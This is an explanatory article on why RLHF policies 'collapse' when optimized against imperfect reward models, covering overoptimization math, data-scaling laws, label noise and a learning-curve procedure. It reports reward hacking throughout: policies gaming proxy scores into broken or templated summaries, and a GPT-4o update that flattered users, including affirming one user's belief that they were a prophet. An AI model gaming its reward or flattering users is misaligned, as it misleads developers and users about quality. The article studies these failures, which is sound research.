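# How reward model data size and domain mismatch predict collapse in reinforcement learning

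## What collapse means and how reward model errors cause it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. Asking people to judge every response during training would cost too much, so developers collect a limited number of judgments beforehand and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In one variant, another AI model supplies the judgments, but the mathematics is the same.

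A reward model only estimates what people want, so reinforcement learning can raise the scores it gives without improving the responses. The severity of this problem depends largely on how many judgments the reward model learned from and how closely the prompts and responses in those judgments resemble the ones it later scores. Practitioners often call the bad results "collapse", but they use the word for several quite different events.

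### The training pipeline

The method took its usual form in two OpenAI papers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended the method to general instructions and produced InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model to imitate example responses written by people. For InstructGPT, this step used about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the starting point for the policy, the language model that reinforcement learning then changes. Developers also keep a frozen copy, the reference policy, to measure how far the policy drifts.

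The next step is to collect comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better response. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons. The labels are noisy because two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. Most of the responses came from supervised policies, and some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

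The reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). To learn from comparisons it needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests dating from 1952. If a labeler preferred response a to response b, the loss on that comparison is

loss = −ln σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

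The σ term is the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeler's choice. Suppose the model scores a at 1.5 and b at 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler will prefer a. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler prefers a and 1.31 if the labeler prefers b. A reward model that scores the two equally gives each a 50% chance, and its loss is 0.69 either way. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same loss. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

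Reinforcement learning is the last step. The policy writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy in small steps so that high-scoring responses become more likely. No human labels enter at this stage. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the reference policy, the objective is to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

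where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The score r(x, y) is now the proxy reward, because it stands in for the quality that developers actually care about. KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference policy's, in units called nats, and the KL coefficient β sets the price of that movement. For a single response the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities. With β at 0.05, a response that is 20 times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy loses 0.05 × ln 20, or about 0.15 points of reward. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from settling on one kind of output, and it keeps the policy's responses close to those that the reward model saw in training.

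### Five outcomes called collapse

Experimenters need a measure of quality other than the proxy, called the gold reward, to tell whether a run helped. Human judgment can serve as the gold reward, but it is expensive, so experimenters often use a much larger reward model instead. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used this design to study overoptimization, the stage of training when proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls.

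*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows the pattern with a reward built from written grading criteria instead of a learned reward model. When the policy trained on medical prompts, the proxy and gold scores rose together at first. Gold peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while the proxy kept climbing to 72%. In a parallel run on science prompts, gold fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

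Gold reward can also stay flat while proxy reward rises. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy that rewarded surface features of the text. Proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over roughly 15,000 scored responses. Gold reward fluctuated around zero throughout, averaging 0.03 over the second half of training, while proxy reward averaged 1.02. The policy ended no better or worse by the gold measure, so this failure is less severe than overoptimization, but it is just as easy to miss when only proxy reward is monitored.

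Readers spot broken text at once. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert gives the example of a response that repeats the word "Javascript" over and over. Loss of diversity is harder to see because each response may read well on its own, even though the policy writes nearly the same thing every time.

Training can also fail numerically, however good the comparisons are. Losses or gradients can grow without limit, or a few bad updates can ruin the model's weights. Ouyang and colleagues found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which was one reason they used a 6-billion-parameter one. Stiennon and colleagues gave separate parameters to the value function, the part of PPO that predicts future reward, because its updates could otherwise damage the policy early in training.

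Most experiments on reward models track gold reward, so they measure overoptimization and failure to improve, and their results bear only indirectly on broken text or lost diversity. This matters less because serious failures often leave the text fluent. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that these failures rarely look like total collapse at the task; the model gets better at looking good to its evaluator. Lambert's main case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and withdrew three days later. Its training included a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the resulting model agreed with almost anything, including one user's belief that they were a prophet. The text was fluent, offline benchmarks looked fine, and people preferred the new model in A/B tests.

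### Why optimization selects for errors

The general principle is Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975 about monetary policy. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later and is a little too strong. The damage comes from errors that favor some responses over others. If a reward model scores every response exactly 5 points too high, it still ranks them correctly, so the top-scoring response is still the best one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a constant error of this sort to show that an imperfect proxy does not by itself cause decline.

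Random noise is the simplest error of that kind. If a noisy reward model scores 100 responses of identical quality, the scores differ only because of the noise, and the top-scoring response is the one with the largest error in its favor. With normally distributed noise, its score overstates its quality by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise on average. Picking the top-scoring response is called best-of-N sampling, and PPO applies a similar pressure by changing the policy.

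When responses do differ in quality, selection gets some of each. Gao and colleagues worked this out for a proxy equal to the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The gold reward one should expect from a high-scoring response is then the average gold reward plus a fraction of the response's lead on the proxy, and the fraction is

Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(noise) ).

If true quality and the noise in the reward model's scores have equal variance, a response that scores 3 points above the mean is, on average, only 1.5 points above the mean in true quality. Halving the standard deviation of the noise raises this to 2.4 points.

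In this model, however, gold reward always rises with proxy reward, though noise makes the gains smaller than they look. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, so they concluded that there was another kind of error. They attributed the fall mainly to how the reward model scores responses unlike its training data. This is called extremal Goodhart, while the noise model describes regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the two to that between extrapolation and interpolation.

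A reward model makes larger errors on kinds of responses that were rare in its training data, because little there corrects them. If many comparisons involve a certain kind of response, scoring that kind wrongly raises the loss, and training corrects the scores. If the comparisons never include a kind of response, any score for it fits the data equally well, and the reward model extends whatever pattern worked elsewhere. In an example from Gao and colleagues, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will then write answers far longer than is useful. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues did show a bias toward length. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the model preferred the improved version less than two thirds of the time, compared with about 76% for human judges.

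A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how such an error can hide until optimization begins. The proxy gives 60% weight to true acceptability and 40% to a spurious feature:

| Response | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reference policy rarely writes C, so comparisons drawn from it would mostly be between A and B, which the proxy ranks correctly. But the proxy gives C the highest score. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β), so C's lead of 0.02 over A has a larger effect as β shrinks. It multiplies the odds of C against A by about 7 at β = 0.01 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.002.

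How far quality falls also depends on how large the rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the goal plus an error and finds only a weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. If very large errors are common enough (a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's), the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, and past that point choosing by score is worse than ignoring the score.

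Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on gold. Out of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on gold. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, and the gold score was back up to 0.55. Gold scores vary erratically like this on single prompts, so the fall in gold reward shows up clearly only in averages over many prompts.

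Sources classify the problem differently, but their descriptions are compatible. Lambert argues that overoptimization is not overfitting, because the policy's proxy reward also rises on held-out prompts, and that the fault lies in the measurement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on the responses that produced its comparisons and on the optimized policy's responses. Both descriptions can hold because a policy can learn to raise the score on new prompts while the reward model generalizes badly to the responses that policy now writes.

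### Prompt shift and output shift

A reward model's inputs can differ from its training data in two ways. One is prompt shift, a difference between the prompts in its training comparisons and those in the reinforcement learning run. Stiennon and colleagues tested for its effects by using reward models trained on Reddit posts to judge summaries of news articles. The larger model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). This result is only partly reassuring, because always choosing the longer summary would have matched the labelers 62.4% of the time. The summaries also came from a supervised model, not from a policy trained against the reward model.

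Output shift is a difference between the responses in the comparisons and the responses the policy now writes. It can happen even when the prompts stay the same. Developers can check for prompt shift before a run starts and can often remove it by collecting comparisons on the right prompts. Output shift grows during the run, and some of it is unavoidable because training is meant to change what the policy writes.

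The best-known illustration is in an appendix to Stiennon and colleagues' September 2020 paper. They trained policies against an early reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with labelers' preferences. The appendix prints samples from a policy that had reached a KL divergence of 250 nats. Its summary of a Reddit post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ends with a profane demand for a change of policy. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge reads "landlord stubbornly postponees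 gettin fridge repair", followed by much the same demand.

These samples show three of the five outcomes. Gold reward had fallen, the text was broken, and summaries of unrelated posts had converged on one template. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

The output shift is visible in the paper's training data. The reward model was trained on about 47,000 comparisons, nearly all between summaries from people, supervised policies or best-of-N selection. Only about 2,600 included a summary from a policy trained with PPO, and that policy's KL divergence from its supervised starting point was just 1.8 nats.

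## How many comparisons the reward model needs

Even 47,000 comparisons did not prevent those broken summaries. Testing whether more data would have helped requires repeating the run with different amounts of it, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a large reward model supplies the labels instead of people. Across these experiments, more comparisons consistently help, but each additional one helps less. The experiments do not provide one number that is enough for every run, mainly because the number needed depends on which prompts and responses the comparisons cover.

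### Experiments with a gold reward model

In 2022, Gao and colleagues designed an experiment that later studies followed. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT both as the labeler and as the gold reward. A policy wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model always labeled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They held back 10,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons to measure validation loss and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized against these proxies with best-of-N sampling and with PPO. They ran PPO without a KL penalty, because a penalty had widened the gap between proxy and gold scores.

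"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" isolated the effect of data by fixing the proxy reward model at 12 million parameters and varying the number of comparisons. More data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. Their validation loss stayed close to 0.693, the value for pure guessing, and optimizing against them produced little gold reward. A run in this range is therefore more likely to fail to improve than to show gold reward rising and then falling from overoptimization.

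Larger reward models needed roughly as many comparisons as small ones to get past this threshold, though they improved faster afterwards. Gao and colleagues warned that the shared threshold contradicted other results inside OpenAI and could be an artifact of their setup.

They also checked whether small datasets gave worse results only because the reward model trained for too few steps. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684 and did not change the gold score. One pass over 8,000 comparisons, which takes as many steps as four passes over 2,000, gave 0.655 and a substantially better gold score. Repeating the same comparisons therefore did not make up for having too few distinct ones.

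Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with equal validation loss would hold up equally well under optimization, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. Best-of-1,000 sampling gave what they called "some weak evidence" for this. If so, validation loss would be a useful predictor because it is easy to measure. But the validation comparisons came from the same source as the training comparisons, so the loss does not directly measure how well a reward model judges new kinds of responses.

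Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although the larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. Two policy sizes are weak evidence, but the result gives no reason to think that a larger policy needs more comparisons to avoid overoptimization.

### Where gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues summarized their runs with two formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one, and let R be the gain in gold reward. Then

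best-of-N: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β ln d).

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, with separate values for each method. This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient, which has the same symbol. Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-N formula was chosen using only data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning fits less well near the start, where its slope is infinite.

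Gold reward peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-N the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β, which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at

d = exp(α/β − 1),

and putting this back into the formula gives a gold reward of β · d at the peak.

With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.20, the ratio α/β is 4. The peak then comes at d = e³, or about 20, which is a KL divergence of about 403 nats, and the gold gain there is 4.0. Raising β by a quarter, to 0.25, lowers the ratio to 3.2 and the gold gain at the peak to 2.3. The peak then comes at about 81 nats, a fifth of the earlier KL divergence.

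Because of this exponential, the formula is poor at forecasting a peak from the early part of a run, when α and β are still uncertain. It also doesn't predict the peak from the number of comparisons. When Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model, the constants changed smoothly. In the reinforcement learning runs, α hardly changed and β fell as the reward model grew. When they varied the amount of data, they found no pattern as clean.

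### A ceiling that rises with the logarithm of the data

In September 2026 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a law for the missing variable, the number of comparisons M. Their theory reduces the problem to picking from a list. There are a great many possible responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of them admissible as answers. Each comparison shows which of two responses has the higher reward, and the choice of pairs cannot depend on the rewards or on the prompt that comes later. The policy then picks an admissible response, subject to an average KL divergence of at most K nats from a reference policy whose choices do not depend on the rewards. Under these conditions no policy can beat the reference by more than

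σ √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

The proof uses two limits, one from K and one from M. The limit from K comes from a standard inequality in information theory, which bounds how much an average can rise when a distribution moves by K nats. If rewards are normally distributed, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), matching the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues saw early in optimization.

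M limits the reward the policy can gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average at most 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore at best find the highest reward among about 2pM random draws, and the average maximum of n normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln n). This bound is somewhat loose, since for 100 draws it gives 3.0σ, while the true average is about 2.5σ.

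Suppose p is 0.01, so that one response in a hundred suits any given prompt, and suppose K is large enough not to matter:

| Comparisons (M) | ln(1 + 2pM), in nats | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.3σ |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.5σ |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by about a fifth. Because the number of comparisons, M, affects the ceiling only through the product pM, increasing p tenfold would have the same effect. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a stylized measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, but don't say how to measure it for a real dataset.

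The middle column gives the KL divergence beyond which more optimization cannot raise the ceiling. These figures do not work as a KL budget for PPO, which used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

The paper also shows that a suitable dataset can get near the upper bound. If the comparisons cover every pair among √(2M) responses, they rank all of those responses, and choosing the top-ranked admissible one comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound when M and K are large. This guarantee requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, which means at least 80,000 comparisons when p is 0.01. The first two rows of the table fall short of that, so they have an upper bound but no guarantee that a dataset can get near it.

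None of this predicts a decline in gold reward. In the construction that nearly reaches the ceiling, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each response's gold reward given the comparisons, and optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers gold reward on average. Overoptimization happens with real reward models because their estimates are worse than this, and the theorem does not cover how much worse.

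### How well the law fits

Aouad and colleagues then tested the shape of the law in a larger version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They paired these into 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all, and labeled them with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, picked the best of N by proxy score, and recorded the highest average gold gain over all values of N, so the results assume that a developer stops increasing N at exactly the right point.

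For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) fit peak gold gain with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a line in √M and 0.571 for a line in M. Returns therefore diminish about as sharply as a logarithm implies, and this held for all three proxy sizes. It also held when the experimenters drew the labels at random from the gold model's preference probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

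The evidence for the square root specifically is weaker. For the smallest proxy, plain ln M fits almost as well, at 0.990, and with noisy labels it fits very slightly better than √(ln M). The data favor √(ln M) more clearly for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The choice hardly matters for planning. Extrapolated from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million, √(ln M) predicts a further gain equal to 30% of the gain between 600 and 300,000, and ln M predicts 37%.

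A more serious problem is that M grew only by adding prompts. The smallest dataset had 300 comparisons on each of two prompts, and the largest had 300 on each of 1,000. The curve could equally well describe the effect of the number of prompts, and the main experiment doesn't separate the two. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons spread over 10,000 prompts is very different from one with the same number of comparisons on 33 prompts.

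The theory also matches the experiment less closely than the fits suggest. It assumes that comparisons give no information about responses they do not include, but the reward models in the experiment scored new responses to new prompts and still chose well, so they must have learned features that carry over. The gold scores also departed from a normal distribution, with a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones on all four prompts examined. The logarithmic curve is best treated as an empirical pattern that the theory makes plausible.

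This pattern was also observed only in selecting among existing responses, since the experiments didn't train a policy. Besides best-of-N, they tested reweighting the same 8,192 responses by an exponential of the proxy score, which imitates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. Both methods use only responses that the reference policy wrote. PPO can reach responses that the reference policy would almost never write, and reward models make their worst errors on those.

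Gao and colleagues' threshold of 2,000 comparisons is probably specific to the small GPT-3 models of 2022. In the experiment, about three of the ten datasets used for each fit had 2,000 comparisons or fewer, and a fit as close as 0.992 makes a long flat stretch at the start unlikely. The threshold is still a sensible warning for anyone planning to train on a few hundred comparisons.

### More prompts or more responses per prompt

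An older experiment, in *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), varied the numbers of prompts and responses separately. It trained reward models on solutions to about 11,000 math questions. One series used all the questions and varied the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40. The other kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting from an eighth of the set. Some datasets from the two series were therefore the same size. For example, 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each and 1,375 questions with 40 each both give 55,000 solutions. At equal size, the datasets with more questions consistently gave better reward models, as measured by best-of-4 and best-of-64 selection on a separate set of math problems. The advantage was larger for best-of-64, which puts more selection pressure on the reward model.

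Hou and colleagues concluded that a team with limited resources should prioritize collecting diverse prompts over collecting more responses to each prompt. They studied problems with clear right answers and labeled each solution as correct or incorrect, so the result may not fully carry over to comparisons of essays or advice. Still, the reason seems general. Later solutions to the same problem tend to repeat the mistakes in earlier ones, while solutions to a new problem contain new mistakes.

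Which responses are compared for each prompt matters too. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 30 language models to 60,000 prompts and tried different rules for choosing which two responses to each prompt a language model would judge. They tested each resulting dataset by training a reward model on it and measuring the model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public set of test cases. They also tested it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

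A few thousand well-chosen comparisons may be enough for DPO but not for a reward model. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen for a large expected difference in quality produced better policies than 60,000 random pairs did. Reward models learned more gradually and needed about 40,000 well-chosen pairs to match the original dataset of 60,000. The best selection rule for DPO, which always paired a response from a very small Qwen model with one from a large one, was the worst for reward models. It improved RewardBench 2 accuracy by 10 points, compared with 28 for random pairs and 34 for the best rule for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this poor result to the rule's lack of variety.

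### Experiments that trained a policy

Few studies vary the number of comparisons and then run reinforcement learning. In the largest recent one, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using labels from a much larger reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the conventional version of the experiment, the starting policy wrote two responses to each of up to 200,000 prompts. The researchers trained a new reward model on the resulting comparisons, then trained the policy against it with a variant of REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO.

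The trained policy's win rate against the starting policy rose with the number of comparisons n, and Asghari and colleagues fitted it with

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants. Under this formula, each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the remaining losses. If b were 0.1, an invented value, a doubling would remove about 7% of them. This is again a pattern of steadily diminishing returns, now with real policy training.

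This experiment has the same flaw as Aouad and colleagues' experiment, plus another. Each prompt contributed exactly one comparison, so the number of comparisons and the number of prompts rose together. The policy also trained on the same batches of prompts, so a larger dataset meant a longer run. Because the experimenters kept whichever checkpoint had the highest win rate on separate test prompts, a policy that peaked and then collapsed would appear in the results only at its peak. The curve therefore shows how much a policy can gain when training stops at the best checkpoint, but not how badly it would do if training continued.

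In the same paper, one system had the current policy write the responses and requested labels for the pairs about which its reward model was least certain. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the result of the conventional version with 200,000. The paper projects a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but that extrapolates far beyond the data. Even the measured tenfold saving is larger than most teams could hope to gain by enlarging a fixed dataset.

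*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) reports a smaller result in the same direction. In its DPO-based experiment, the final policy's helpfulness score fell as training used smaller shares of a set of about 27,000 comparisons.

The prompts used in the reinforcement learning stage are separate from the comparisons used to train the reward model. They need no human labels and are easy to add, but adding them does not repair a weak reward model. When Hou and colleagues gave PPO more than 200,000 prompts, the proxy reward rose steadily, while results on reasoning benchmarks improved quickly at first and then hardly at all. Having too few prompts also does harm. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where an AI judge supplied the reward, cutting the training data to 20% made reward on the training prompts rise faster,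 while accuracy on the validation prompts got worse.

### Noisy labels

Unlike the gold models in most of these experiments, people label inconsistently, and public datasets contain many questionable labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels at odds with a model's predictions, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Cleanlab flagged 39% of about 320,000 labels. Many of these may be reasonable judgments about close calls, so the figure reflects ambiguity in the data as much as labeling mistakes.

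In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) deliberately flipped labels in four public datasets and found that reward models' accuracy held up until 30–40% of the labels were flipped. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. These percentages understate the loss, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A reward model that starts at 70% accuracy and keeps 90% of it falls to 63%, losing 7 of its 20 points above chance. If it kept only 79%, it would lose about 15 of the 20.

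In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on clean labels scored 84.3% on RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark above. The score fell to 75.7% when half the training labels were arbitrary. Accuracy fell most on harder chat questions and reasoning, and least on safety questions.

Label noise also shrinks the differences between scores, even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose a response should win a comparison 95% of the time, but labelers flip 30% of labels at random. The response will then win 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 68%, of the recorded comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score difference that fits the labels falls from ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, to ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. Accuracy can stay the same because the better response still gets the higher score. But the reward for improvement shrinks to about a quarter, so a given KL coefficient restrains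 the policy about four times as strongly unless the developers rescale the scores. Shen and colleagues observed this shrinkage in the predicted probabilities, which moved closer to 50% as they added noise.

More comparisons can make up for randomly flipped labels. When two responses are closely matched, a flip rate of ε multiplies the information in each label by (1 − 2ε)². At a 30% flip rate, this factor is 0.16, so a team needs about six times as many comparisons to estimate the same score difference equally well. Labeling each pair more carefully may cost less than collecting the extra comparisons.

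Extra data cannot remove errors that labelers share. If they consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, a larger dataset teaches the reward model that preference more reliably. Errors are also spread unevenly across comparisons. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CleanRM* that almost everyone will reject a reply that changes a meeting from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m., but people will disagree about whether a sympathetic reply is better than a practical one.

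To correct for wrong labels, Pan and colleagues have experts check a small set and use it to estimate how likely each of the other labels is to be wrong. They then adjust the training loss for the estimated error rates. If good and bad responses both get the wrong label 30% of the time, the corrected loss for a positive label is 1.75 times the usual loss minus 0.75 times the loss for the opposite label. On average this equals the loss on clean labels, if the estimated error rates are right. The method applies to ratings of single responses, such as likes, and in their experiments it beat other methods of correcting for noise. Auditing a small sample is useful for comparisons too, since without an audit nobody can tell whether a reward model has stopped improving for lack of data or because the labels are inconsistent.

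### Drawing a learning curve

Published curves are a poor substitute for one's own because the gain from more data varies between datasets. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.1% more validation accuracy per doubling for Stiennon and colleagues' summarization data. For PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, they measured average gains of 2.4–4.7%, depending on the model. On RewardBench, which covers a wider range of tasks, extra data from the same source often did not help and sometimes hurt. The following procedure requires little beyond the comparisons themselves. It combines parts of the experiments above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

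1. **Reserve prompts.** Take about 1,000 prompts from the set that the reinforcement learning run will use, and keep every comparison on them out of training. Splitting the data by comparison would put the same prompts on both sides and flatter the results.

2. **Build nested subsets.** With 16,000 comparisons, train on 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and all 16,000, so that each set contains the smaller ones. Add whole prompts at random and keep the number of comparisons per prompt constant. If many prompts have several comparisons, make one extra set with half as many prompts and twice as many comparisons on each. It will show whether prompts or labels are the scarcer resource.

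3. **Train several reward models at each size.** Start them all from the same checkpoint and make the same number of passes over the data. Use at least three random seeds, because differences between seeds can be as large as the effect of a doubling. Check that the learning rate suits both the smallest and the largest set.

4. **Record validation loss and accuracy.** A loss near 0.693 means that the reward model has learned almost nothing. For accuracy, the natural yardstick is the rate at which two labelers agree on the same pairs.

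5. **Measure best-of-N selection.** Sample 64 responses to each reserved prompt from the starting policy and score them with a judge that had no part in the training labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) did this with 1,000 prompts, 8 responses to each, and two published reward models as judges. The responses and the judge's scores serve for every reward model, so each new one only has to rank them. To get results for every N from a single pool of S responses, sort the pool by proxy score from lowest to highest. The response in position i is the best of a random group of N with probability C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(S, N), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Average the judge's scores with these weights.

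6. **Plot the highest gain against the logarithm of the number of comparisons.** Suppose the gain over a randomly chosen response is 0.50 with 2,000 comparisons, then 0.62, 0.71 and 0.78. The doublings added 0.12, 0.09 and 0.07, so another 16,000 comparisons would probably add 0.05 or 0.06. If seeds differ by 0.02, that gain is real, and the remaining question is whether it is worth the cost of labeling. If they differ by 0.10, the curve cannot settle the matter. When the curve is flat, more data of the same kind is unlikely to help, and the money is better spent on new prompts, cleaner labels or a larger reward model.

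7. **Confirm the result with two short reinforcement learning runs.** Best-of-64 corresponds to only about 3.2 nats, and a policy in training can go much further. Train one policy against the reward model from the smallest set and another against the one from the full set, with identical settings, and have the judge score both at regular intervals. If gold reward peaks later or higher with the full set, the extra comparisons are giving the policy more room to improve. If the two curves turn down at the same point, the number of comparisons is probably not what limits the run.

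## Using an off-the-shelf reward model or training one in-domain

A learning curve requires comparisons, and many teams have none. They start instead with a reward model that someone else has published, which is free to download and needs no labels. Its developers, however, chose their own prompts, collected responses from other language models, and often built on a different base model. (A reward model starts out as an ordinary language model, its base model, and developers replace the final layer with one that outputs a score.)

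Using an off-the-shelf reward model mainly saves the cost of labels. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the price of a smaller contract for human comparisons at about $500,000. The vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer usually has to discard more of the data from the early batches than from the later ones.

Training a reward model takes little computing time compared with running PPO. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) needed about 64 GPU-hours per pass over the data to train a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Each of their PPO runs took 16 GPUs for two days, or 768 GPU-hours, so one pass of reward model training adds about 8% to the computing time of a single run. A team that can use public comparisons therefore saves little by downloading a finished reward model.

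### Seventeen reward models and one policy

Malik and colleagues trained the same policy against 17 reward models. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. The PPO prompts came from the Tulu preference mix, a set of about 270,000 comparisons labeled by GPT-4o. The policy itself generated some of the responses in the mix.

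Some of the reward models were trained on the Tulu mix, some on 80,000 comparisons that the developer Skywork selected from public datasets, and some on both. Most used a version of Tulu 3 8B as their base model, while three used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model. Three of the Tulu-based reward models were trained on deliberately flipped labels to provide bad examples.

The KL coefficient was 0.05. The experimenters measured each trained policy by its average score on nine standard tests, on which the starting policy scored 54.1. They also had each reward model pick the best of 16 responses from the starting policy on seven tests. The RewardBench 2 column below gives each reward model's score on that benchmark. Most of the benchmark consists of picking the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would score about 25.

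| Base model | Comparisons | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu RL | Tulu and Skywork | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
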